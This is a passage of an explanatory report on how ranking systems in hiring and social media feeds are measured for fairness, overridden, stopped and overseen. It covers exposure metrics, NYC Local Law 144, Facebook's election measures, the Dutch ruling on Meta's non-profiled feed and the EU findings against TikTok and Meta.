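If the four candidates count as equally suitable, each should average 0.64. Alternating the two orders gives the groups equal exposure, but within each group one person still gets more than the other. The candidates who move between first and third place average 0.75, while those who move between second and fourth average 0.53. Rotating all four candidates through every place gives each of them 0.64.

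More randomness makes exposure more equal, but it also moves less relevant items up. Shuffling the whole collection would give every item equal exposure, but the ranking would be nearly useless. Diaz and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. An operator can often control it with one setting for the amount of randomness.

Employers might also find it odd if the order changed whenever they reloaded the page. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that the same user always sees the same order. This is less confusing, but an agency that fills hundreds of posts from one account might see the same candidate first every time.

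Randomising helps less when someone applies for a single vacancy. The employer with 400 applications makes only one list, for one recruiter. A random draw among applicants near the cut-off would treat them equally, but those who lost would not get another chance on a later list.

### Group, distribution and target metrics

*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of metric for the exposure of providers, meaning whoever supplies the items, such as sellers or musicians. Group metrics compare the exposure of groups chosen in advance. Distribution metrics, such as the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, summarise how evenly exposure is spread over all providers, without using groups. Target metrics measure how far exposure is from a stated ideal. The table applies one metric of each kind to the four candidates.

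| Metric | Original order only | Two orders alternating | All four rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group: Y's exposure ÷ X's | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distribution: entropy index with α = 2 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Target: squared distance from exposure proportional to merit | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.0003 |

An overseer who used only the group metric would consider the problem solved once the two orders alternated. The other two metrics still show about a quarter of the original unfairness.

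The generalised entropy index in the table is the basis of Li and colleagues' framework. For values of α other than 0 and 1, which have their own formulas, it is

index = Σ[(*e* ÷ *ē*)^α − 1] ÷ (*n* × α × (α − 1)),

where *e* is each provider's exposure, *ē* the average exposure and *n* the number of providers. A low α gives more weight to neglected providers and a high α to dominant ones. The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. In the original order, 63% of it lies between X and Y. Alternating the orders removes that part, and what remains is all within the groups.

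Li and colleagues used the index to compare eight methods of making recommendations fairer, on data from Amazon, the games shop Steam and the review site BeerAdvocate. In one comparison on BeerAdvocate, FairRec was the fairest method by the Gini coefficient, but ElasticRank was the fairest by Shannon entropy, another distribution metric. The index suggests that they disagreed because FairRec, which did better at low values of α, helped neglected breweries more, while ElasticRank did better at limiting the dominant ones. Since the metrics measure different things, an operator has to decide which matters before it sees the results.

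Reviewers who rely on a single metric can also approve a change that hurts some providers. On the Amazon data, one method improved the Gini coefficient from 0.918 to 0.894, but the index at α = 0 worsened from 9.5 to 13.2, probably because the least visible brands had fallen further behind.

At α = 0, the index's formula breaks down for providers with no exposure. In one run on Steam, an ordinary recommender gave no exposure to 23 of 42 publishers. Li and colleagues replace each zero with a tiny number, but the choice of number affects the result. With the smallest value they tried, a method that reached every publisher scored as fairer than one that missed two, but with larger values the order reversed. An overseer should therefore also count the providers with no exposure.

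Target metrics depend just as much on the choice of target. A music service could aim to give every artist equal exposure, or exposure in proportion to the size of their catalogue. The same recommendations could look fair by one standard and badly unfair by the other.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-known legal metric for hiring software doesn't reflect most of a ranking's order. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law applies when an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists rankings among the outputs covered.

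For tools that score applicants, the auditor calculates

scoring rate = share of a group scoring above the median,

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest group's scoring rate.

Suppose the employer's 400 applicants are 200 women and 200 men, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if men hold the first 100 places and women the next 100, a recruiter who opens only the first 20 applications will see none from women.

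The four candidates show the opposite error. Both members of X score above the median and neither member of Y does, so Y's impact ratio is 0, the worst possible, even though the groups' average scores differ by only 0.02. The calculation uses scores, not positions, so alternating the orders or rotating the candidates would leave the ratio at 0.

For tools that select people, the auditor compares the share of each group selected. Treating the first 20 places as a selection would immediately show that women are missing from them. But the rule gives no separate calculation for rankings, so an employer could plausibly choose the median test for a ranker that produces scores. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, point out that groups can have unequal visibility in a ranked list even when their proportions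 are balanced. Auditors could reduce the problem by repeating the count at several cut-offs, including the one the recruiter uses.

The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. They do not cover age or disability, so an audit could comply and still miss a ranker that puts older applicants last. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool, and a bad result for one kind of job may not show up in the pooled data.

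### Assumed attention curves

Exposure metrics account for order, but their accuracy depends on how well their weights match what people look at. Changing the weights greatly changes the result for the four candidates.

| Assumption about attention | Y's exposure as a share of X's |
|---|---|
| Each place gets 90% of the attention of the one above | 81% |
| Logarithmic weights (1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43) | 57% |
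| Each place gets half the attention of the one above | 25% |
| Employers look only at the first two | 0% |

The logarithmic weights work especially badly for the employer who receives 400 applications and opens only the first 20. They give the 21st applicant 98% as much exposure as the 20th, and they assign 88% of all exposure to the 380 applications that nobody opens. The employer should set every weight after the 20th to zero.

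The attention an item gets can also depend on the items ranked above it. Diaz and colleagues describe a model in which people stop once they have found something relevant. Under this model, a relevant candidate in first place reduces the attention that everyone below receives, so no fixed set of position weights is correct.

An operator can measure attention instead of assuming it. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions eye-tracking and swap experiments. In a swap experiment, the system randomly shows the same item in different positions, and the difference in clicks shows the effect of position. A recruitment site could start with its logs of which positions in the results employers open, though it would need to measure again whenever it changed the screen layout.

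### Biased estimates of merit

If the estimates of merit are biased, allocating exposure in proportion to them reproduces the bias. Suppose all four candidates really have a 0.80 chance of suiting the job, but the model gives Y's candidates 0.64. The proportional condition then requires Y to have 80% of X's exposure, and a ranking that meets this condition gets a perfect fairness score.

Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevance is known, and acknowledge that they don't address this problem. They note that the women's slightly lower scores in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased. Biega and colleagues use the system's own predictions as the best available evidence of relevance. They suggest that an operator who suspects bias but cannot confidently correct it should give everyone equal attention, whatever their scores. That is reasonable for four near-equal candidates,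 but for 400 applicants of whom 40 are suitable, it would mean ignoring the ranker.

People also disagree about what merit means. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, observes that most merit-based metrics take the score at face value, although people's views of merit depend on their idea of equal opportunity. One employer might treat an unbroken career as a sign of commitment, while another might think rewarding it penalises parents.

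An overseer can test the estimates by having people rate a random sample blind and comparing their ratings with the scores for each group, though the raters may be biased too.

### People missing from the calculation

A metric calculated from ranked lists leaves out anyone the system removed earlier. Suppose 40 women and 40 men apply, and a filter removes 20 of the women before ranking. If the remaining 20 women and the 40 men get the same average exposure, the ratio of women's to men's average exposure is 1.00. Counting the removed women as having zero exposure lowers it to 0.50. The overseer therefore needs a list of everyone who was eligible, which the ranker's logs may not contain.

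Merging small providers can hide them in a similar way. To simplify their data, Li and colleagues combined 614 small breweries, nearly half of the total, into a single provider. They warn that this may conceal differences among those breweries.

Group metrics also require knowing who belongs to which group. New York's rule excludes people whose sex, race or ethnicity is unknown, and requires only that the audit report their number. In one of the rule's examples, the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, an impact ratio of 0.98. It also assessed 250 people who were left out of the calculation. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.81. This is the extreme case, but people who decline to state their sex or ethnicity may well differ from those who answer.

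Distribution metrics don't require this information. An overseer can use them to learn that a tenth of sellers get almost no exposure, but not whether those sellers have anything in common.

### Exposure that does not become income

Sellers and restaurants want customers rather than exposure itself. In *Beyond Exposure*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) define income as exposure multiplied by the value of a unit of exposure at the time and place it occurs. They require total income to be proportional to relevance.

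Suppose a delivery app gives two equally good restaurants equal exposure by alternating them between first and second place, with A always first at lunchtime and B always first in mid-afternoon. Second place gets 0.63 times the exposure of first. If a unit of exposure brings in 1 unit of income at lunchtime and 0.2 in mid-afternoon, A earns 1 + (0.63 × 0.2) = 1.13 and B earns 0.63 + 0.2 = 0.83. B earns 74% of what A does, and a metric that counts only exposure would not show the difference.

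*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that a ranking policy can allocate exposure exactly in proportion to merit and still leave some items much worse off than they would be in another item's positions. This can happen when an item gets plenty of exposure, but to people who don't want it.

Measuring income instead of exposure would be difficult because a platform often doesn't know what happened after a click. Jobindex, for example, doesn't know whom employers hired. Income also depends on prices, photographs and customers' prejudices, and it is debatable whether a ranking should make up for those. An overseer could reasonably use exposure as the main measure and check orders or interviews from time to time.

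### Limits, monitoring and the duty to act

A metric contributes to oversight only if people set a limit for it, monitor it, and have to act when it crosses that limit. Local Law 144 requires impact ratios to be calculated and published, but the rule sets no minimum. In the rule's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", the impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, far below the 0.8 threshold under which US regulators may investigate. Those groups are small, so chance may explain part of the gap. The rule does not require the employer to investigate the result or stop using the tool, though discrimination law still applies.

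Monitoring has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", with problems in handling complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city did little to look for violations itself and has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more and better audits, but the law would still set no limit.

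The recruitment site could set itself a stricter rule. For example, it could require Y's exposure to be at least 90% of X's over the latest 200 lists and have a named overseer check this every week. If Y's exposure fell below that limit, the site would have to correct the ranking rule or go back to the previous version within seven days. The rule needs many lists because exposure varies by chance. If the site decides at random which pair goes on top, Y's exposure could easily be anywhere from 80% to 125% of X's after 20 lists. After 200 lists, the range narrows to 93–108%, so a fair system would seldom fall below 90%.

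The site should also choose the metric, the weights and the groups in advance. Whoever sets the limit needs the authority to accept some loss of ranking quality, because an overseer without that authority can report unfairness but probably won't reduce it.

Engineers can now train rankers on exposure directly. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works for any fairness measure that is a smooth function of exposure. This makes a limit easier to meet, but a ranker trained on a metric will score well on it even if the assumed weights are wrong. The overseer should therefore also check something not used in training, such as how often employers open the profiles of each group's candidates.

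## Overriding, correcting and stopping a ranking system

An overseer who finds a fault in a ranking needs a way to correct it. The controls range from moving one item to switching the ranker off, and the broader ones are usually in the hands of engineers, senior managers or another company. The table lists the controls for the employer with 400 applications and for the social media feed, with rough estimates of how quickly each takes effect.

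| Lever | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What else it changes | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move or remove one item | Recruiter; platform moderator | Minutes | The place of every item it passes | Both positions, the reason, and who crossed the cut-off |
| Correct an input and rerun | Recruiter or provider; platform engineer | Minutes to hours | The place of every item it passes | Old and new input, model version |
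| Widen the cut-off | Recruiter; platform engineer | At once, though reading takes hours | No one's place | Old and new cut-off |
| Change a weight or filter | Provider; platform engineers | Hours, or weeks with a trial | Every list | Reason, expected effect, measured effect |
| Return to an earlier model | Provider; platform engineers | Minutes to days | Every list | Both versions and the fault |
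| Switch the ranker off | Employer; platform managers | Minutes | Every list | Fallback order, conditions for restarting |

### Moving one applicant

A recruiter who moves an applicant from 57th place to 15th pushes the applicant in 20th below the cut-off. The displaced applicant loses about as much as the promoted one gains. The AI Act requires the employer to tell the displaced applicant that it used a ranker, but not that someone overrode it at their expense.

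Overrides tend to go to people who ask for them. If confident applicants complain more often, a recruiter who grants every reasonable complaint could make the shortlist less fair, even though each decision is sensible. An ordinary log might show only whom the recruiter moved up, so the employer should also record who dropped off the shortlist as a result and compare the two groups from time to time.

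The recruiter can avoid pushing anyone out by spending five more minutes to read the promoted application as well as the original 20. The applicants will still compete for a limited number of interviews, but the recruiter will have read all their applications.

In a feed, moving one post can affect millions of lists. If a platform pins a flood warning to the top of every feed, the post each user would have seen first drops to second place and loses 37% of its exposure under the logarithmic weights used earlier. The people who wrote those posts won't find out either, though few would have much reason to object.

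### Correcting an input or widening the cut-off

An applicant may rank low because the software misread their CV. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note that extracting information from CVs is still difficult because people lay out and word them differently.

If CV-ranking software misreads a two-column layout and records a six-year career break that never happened, the recruiter should correct the dates and rerun the ranking instead of moving the applicant by hand. The rerun shows where the applicant would have ranked without the error, which may still be low. It has to use the same version of the model, because a different version could change the ranking for unrelated reasons. The software has probably misread other two-column CVs too, so the overseer should look for those and correct them even if nobody has complained.

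Widening the cut-off is useful when the recruiter suspects a fault but can't identify it. Reading 60 applications instead of 20 takes another 3 hours and 20 minutes, and nobody loses a place. It doesn't help a suitable applicant in 300th place, or one whom a filter removed before scoring. On a feed, users can widen the cut-off themselves by scrolling. The company can let more candidates through the early stages, which takes more computing power.

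### Changing the rule or the model

A recruiter usually cannot change the ranker's weights. The provider can, but if other employers share the ranker, the change may re-order their applicants too. An employer that wants the ranker to give less weight to an unbroken career therefore needs either its own setting or a contract that lets it influence the weights.

A platform's engineers can change a weight quickly, but it is hard to limit the effects to the problem they want to fix. Lowering the weight of replies, for example, would push down posts that provoke quarrels, but also requests for advice, which attract replies too. A trial on a small share of users could reveal this in a few days or weeks. In an emergency, the company could reasonably make the change first and measure it afterwards, if it keeps a holdout group on the old weight.

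Returning to an earlier model is often the quickest way to end a fault that began with an update, if the company has kept the old model and the code that prepares its inputs. A recruitment provider that builds on another company's language model may lose this option if the supplier withdraws the old version. Punzi and colleagues warn that such providers may struggle even to get the technical information they need to show they comply with the AI Act.

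Restoring an earlier model brings back any faults that the update had fixed, and it doesn't undo everything the faulty model did. Clicks from the faulty period will enter the next round of training unless someone excludes them, and users will keep following the accounts they found then. Gauthier and colleagues explained the small effect of switching off X's algorithm this way: users still followed accounts they had found while it was on.

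### What remains after a ranker stops

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a stop button that brings a system to a halt in a "safe state". A factory saw is safe once the blade stops moving, but when a ranker stops, any screen that lists the job applications or posts still has to put them in some order. The overseer can therefore either show no list or switch to another ranking rule.

Showing nothing may suit the employer, since keeping a vacancy open for three more days usually does little harm. But a blank feed during a flood could cut people off from warnings and their families. The table compares four alternatives.

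| Fallback | 400 job applications | Social media feed |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Favours people who applied late | Favours accounts that post often |
| Random | Gives each applicant a 5% chance of being among the 20 read | Buries urgent posts and breaks up conversations |
| Alphabetical | Favours the same surnames at every vacancy | Puts the same accounts on top every day |
| Unranked pool | Works if the employer reads everything | Leaves users to search for what they want |

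Random order gives every applicant an equal chance, but it ignores their merits. If 40 of the 400 are suitable, a random 20 would include two of them on average, while the ranker's top 20 in the earlier example included 14. About one time in nine, the random 20 would include none. To find 14 suitable people this way, the recruiter would have to read about 140 applications, which would take nearly 12 hours. Stopping a biased ranker can therefore give applicants more equal access to the shortlist but leave fewer suitable people on it.

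An unranked pool avoids this problem if the employer can spare 33 hours to read the applications. The screen would still list them in some order, and a tired reader may judge the last hundred differently from the first. If several people share the reading, each should get the applications in a different random order.

The usual fallback for feeds is to show the newest posts first. In September 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by up to 50% when people switch off recommendations, and that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* points out that he gave no figures for wellbeing or regret. Lower engagement alone does not make a fallback unsafe. Crowding by frequent posters is a more serious drawback, but a platform could limit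 it by capping the number of posts from each account.

The safe state for a ranking system has to be a fallback that someone has chosen and tested before an emergency. A social media platform that stops its ranker should keep its checks for rule-breaking posts running, especially because showing the newest posts first increased the amount of untrustworthy content people saw in trials on Facebook and Instagram. An employer that ranks job applications might choose to pause for a day, then read 100 applications picked at random from those that meet the listed requirements.

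### Facebook's break-glass measures

Facebook used several of these controls around the 2020 US election. The company spent months refining emergency plans, which it called "break the glass" measures, in case the result was contested. One measure was to slow the creation of new groups, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, puts the total number of measures at 63. They included demoting posts that were likely to contain hate speech or incitement to violence, or that had keywords linked to claims of voter fraud.

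Facebook also decided when to end its election measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company rolled back as many as 22 measures after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* gives examples, such as freezing comments on some group posts and preventing groups from adding election-denial terms to their names. But Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) says that many measures were still in place more than a month after major news outlets called the result. Both accounts can be true, but they don't show which measures were active on a given day.

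On 6 January 2021, a crowd trying to overturn the presidential election result stormed the US Capitol. Fortune (2021) reported, citing leaked documents, that Facebook applied its most powerful measures only after the violence had begun. Managers approved several more at emergency meetings later that day. Facebook calls it absurd to blame the attack on how it used one set of measures. The published evidence is not enough to tell whether keeping all the measures in place would have made a difference.

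Facebook tried to deal with the movement to overturn the election post by post and group by group, although much of the harm came from how the groups worked together. An internal analysis quoted by Fortune concluded that an early focus on individual violations "made us miss the harm in the broader network". Removing single items is a poor remedy for that kind of harm.

Facebook promised, including under oath to Congress, to stop recommending political groups, but the measure did not fully work. On 19 January 2021 journalists revealed that Facebook was still recommending them, and a Facebook team began investigating the same day. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) attributes the failure to technical miscommunications and high-level decisions. An overseer who uses a control should therefore check what users see afterwards, because the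 recorded setting may be wrong.

Outsiders learned most of this from Frances Haugen, a former employee turned whistleblower. Her lawyers gave redacted documents to Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained them (NPR, 2021). Szymielewicz writes that outsiders still know very little about what Facebook changed or what effect the changes had. The measures also complicated the academic trial of newest-first feeds described earlier.

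A company could have answered many of these questions with a public log of each measure's purpose, start date and condition for ending. Publishing keyword filters immediately would help people evade them, but the company could release such details a few months later.

### The non-profiling option and the Dutch case against Meta

Users can also change the ranking of their own feeds. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Article 27 requires platforms that offer a choice of rankings to make that choice directly and easily accessible.

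A feed without profiling still needs a ranking rule. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, according to Verdict's *TikTok announces new features to appease EU Digital Services Act*. Popularity partly reflects what the ordinary ranker has already promoted, so that ranker still has some influence on what users see when they choose this option.

In April 2025 four campaign groups filed a complaint about Facebook and Instagram. One of them, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), argued that Meta had made the option counter-intuitive and prevented users from making it their default. Another, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, then sued Meta in Amsterdam, seeking an urgent ruling before the Dutch elections of 29 October.

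On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta over Facebook and Instagram returning users to the profiled feed when they reopened the service or moved to another section. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that making people choose again and again "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users’ autonomy". The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed and to make the non-profiled option easy to reach on several screens where it was not.

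Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because, Meta said, it was fixing technical problems. Regulators should therefore not simply accept a company's estimate of how long a change to its interface will take.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders against Meta and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. The penalty is €100,000 a day, so Meta would now reach the limit after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Meta had withdrawn its main objections from the appeal before the ruling, though it still disputes that it broke the law. The court did not consider whether the alternative feed lacked essential functions, because Bits of Freedom had not made that part of its claim. Meta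 has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

Checking compliance from outside was difficult. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing with help from users and experts. Meta introduced the changes in phases and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen, so a tester who saw the old screen could not tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order. By August 2026 Meta appeared to be complying.

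Meta's auditors had missed the problem. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits under the Digital Services Act, the accounting firm EY inspected Facebook and Instagram and found the option "directly and easily accessible". For YouTube, EY said it had also compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. This comparison is a better test of whether a control works, but an auditor would have had to close and reopen the app to find the fault in Meta's services.

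### How many people use the controls

No platform appears to publish the share of its EU users who choose the non-profiling feed. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often people switch, which suggests that it did not have this data. Szymielewicz says that few people choose these feeds and that many who try them switch back because the experience is poor.

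Use of other optional controls is mostly low. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) found in company documents from US lawsuits that often fewer than 2% of minors used safety features such as screen-time tools and reminders to take a break. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break feature. TikTok reported that 2.6 million EU users had filtered keywords or hashtags by March 2025, but Chapman and Steinberg note that this number alone does not show whether the filters work.

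People who rarely use feed controls may still be dissatisfied with their feeds. Platforms may have little reason to make the controls effective. TikTok's leaders, for example, initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. Participants in an interview study, *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), often tried to steer recommendations by changing how long they looked at a post. Twelve participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when the recommendations became repetitive or no longer interested them. They were less likely to open the page of accounts they followed, because posts from those accounts already appeared in the main feed.

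Prompts and lasting defaults might increase the use of user controls. In September 2026, Australia's government announced a plan to make platforms notify users and offer them a choice of default feed (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*). However, *Digital Duty of Care*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, notes that the draft legislation does not directly contain this duty, which would apparently depend on a ministerial power. If the prompts go ahead, the share of people who opt out will be a better guide to what users want than the current figures.

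### Whether user choice counts as oversight

A user can reject the ranker's output by turning off profiling, without anyone's permission, but this changes only that user's feed. If 1% of the 10 million users in the feed example did so, the ranker would still determine 2.97 billion impressions a day. If what the ranker shows other users leads them to harass someone, that person cannot stop the harassment by changing their own settings.

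Users also see too little of the system to oversee it. A user can notice that their own feed is full of quarrels, but not that the ranker shows more quarrels to teenagers or ranks posts in one language lower than posts in others. Letting users switch off the ranker also doesn't protect the people and items being ranked. An author can't switch it off in readers' feeds, and in recruitment that option belongs to the recruiter, not the applicants.

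Treating this choice as oversight could weaken accountability. As Szymielewicz notes, citing the Knight-Georgetown Institute, platforms can offer a poor alternative and then claim that users prefer engagement-based ranking. Responsibility would then shift to users, much as Green fears it shifts to front-line reviewers. Still, how many people switch, and why, is useful evidence for an overseer who can change the ranking rule.

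A US settlement Meta reached in August 2026 combines user choice with outside supervision. From December, American teenagers on Instagram will be able to choose a newest-first feed of accounts they follow as their default (Hutchinson, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, 2026). Meta says it will periodically remind them of the option and that parents can require this setting. An independent auditor will have access to relevant company data, systems and staff, and will report to a committee of state attorneys general (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Courts can enforce the terms, most of which last ten years. The auditor and the courts come much closer to overseeing the system than the teenagers do, because they can examine what happens to many users and require Meta to act.

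## Laws and audits that oversee a ranking system as a whole

The independent auditor in Meta's US settlement will study how Instagram treats many users, without approving individual posts. Two European laws take a similar approach. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the harm their recommenders may cause. The Platform Work Directive requires companies such as Uber that organise work through an app to evaluate how their software affects the people who do that work. Neither law covers the employer with 400 applications, because that employer is not a platform.

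### Four duties under the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the DSA requires all but small online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. The explanations platforms now publish typically list signals such as likes, follows and viewing time. Users can learn from them which kinds of behaviour affect the feed, but not by how much. For example, a platform could truthfully state that replies count for more than likes whether a reply had a weight of 4 or 6, but changing the weight from 4 to 6 reverses the order of posts A and B in the earlier example.

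The duties to assess and reduce risk, in Articles 34 and 35, apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect, these companies must assess *systemic risks*, the society-wide harms that their services may cause. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, list the four categories in the law:

- the spread of illegal content;
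- effects on fundamental rights;
- effects on democratic processes and public security;
- effects on public health, minors, mental well-being and gender-based violence.

The company must consider how its recommender's design affects these risks, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. So far, platforms have produced yearly reports under these rules, and in 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's and Meta's assessments inadequate.

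Article 37 requires the same companies to pay an outside firm to audit their compliance every year. The firm's fee cannot depend on the result, and the firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. If the auditor's opinion on any duty is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations or why it will not follow them. Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. The reports give outsiders another source of information, but EY's audit missed the fault in Meta's non-profiling option that led to the Amsterdam ruling.

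Article 40 lets researchers ask platforms for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, they can also apply through a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks. Internal data is more useful for studying rankings, because public data does not show who saw a post or which posts the ranker left out.

Progress on researchers' access to platform data has been slow. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) notes that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found this access inadequate at several platforms, including TikTok. The finding was still preliminary in November 2026. The Commission did reach a final decision against X in December 2025, fining it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

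### TikTok's For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole" effect of its main feed, For You. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. This can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

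Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in how such systems are designed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including some from a trend called "what I eat in a day". A moderator checking these videos one at a time would have had no reason to remove any.

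A user who sees 300 videos a day would take about 67 days to see 20,000. That is enough to show that a feed can become narrow, but not how many users this happens to. TikTok's internal data might show how many. Officials told journalists that they had not needed the exact algorithm, and that they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game the tests. This secrecy is sensible for a regulator that will test the feed again, but it prevents outsiders from judging how strong the evidence is.

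TikTok had already identified the problem, under the name "Concentrated Content", in its 2025 risk assessment. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the company gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk from medium-high to medium. The assessment gives little information about how often the feed recommends similar videos, or whether they become more extreme.

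The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos. TikTok does not say how much repetition it allows. To support its medium rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits, so the number of removals is no evidence that dispersion works.

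A more relevant measure would be how often teenagers see, say, ten dieting videos within an hour, with and without dispersion. TikTok may have been able to calculate this. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A control group can show whether a safeguard works, but 10% is far more than a large service needs. With 10 million users, that would be a million people, about five times as many as in the earlier example of detecting a rare harm.

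The Commission also considers TikTok's user controls ineffective because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the press release, gives the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over users' requests to see less of something. Suppose a dieting video scores 0.30 and a cookery video 0.15, based on expected viewing time. If tapping "not interested" lowers the dieting video's score by 0.10, it still ranks first, by 0.20 to 0.15.

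Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls more accessible, and test the recommender regularly. Ignoring viewing time should help people who watch something upsetting without wanting more of it. It would do less for someone with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos, and TikTok might argue that a like is an explicit preference. Regular tests would show whether the changes had reduced repetition.

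TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". It can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its global revenue, so the maximum fine cannot be calculated from public figures.

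The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. In July, in its third set of preliminary findings against TikTok that year, the Commission said that TikTok should stop using its For You feed to recommend minors' videos to other users. This demand is unusual because it would protect the people whose videos TikTok ranks, as well as those who watch them.

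### Instagram and Facebook

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (10 July 2026) makes a similar case against Meta. The table compares it with the November findings on TikTok.

| | TikTok | Instagram and Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Repeated recommendations of similar content | Features that encourage compulsive use |
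| Gap in the risk assessment | How the feed leads users into rabbit holes | Minors' use at night, and the effect of formats such as reels |
| Ineffective safeguards | Dispersion, refreshing, "not interested" | Time limits, parental controls, safety tips |
| Change to the ranking | Stop using viewing time; rely more on stated preferences | Make it "less engagement-oriented" |
| Other changes | More accessible controls, regular tests | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective screen-time breaks |

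The Commission based its findings against Meta on the company's risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, and on published research and interviews with experts. It found that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers. Parental controls work only if parents have the skill and time to understand them.

The change the Commission wants Meta to make to its ranking is much harder to check than the one it wants from TikTok. An inspector with access to TikTok's system could tell whether viewing time still affects the scores. But Meta could slightly reduce the weight of one engagement signal and say that its feeds were now less engagement-oriented. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook, which could lead to a more specific demand. Meta faces the same maximum fine as TikTok, 6% of turnover.

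### The Platform Work Directive

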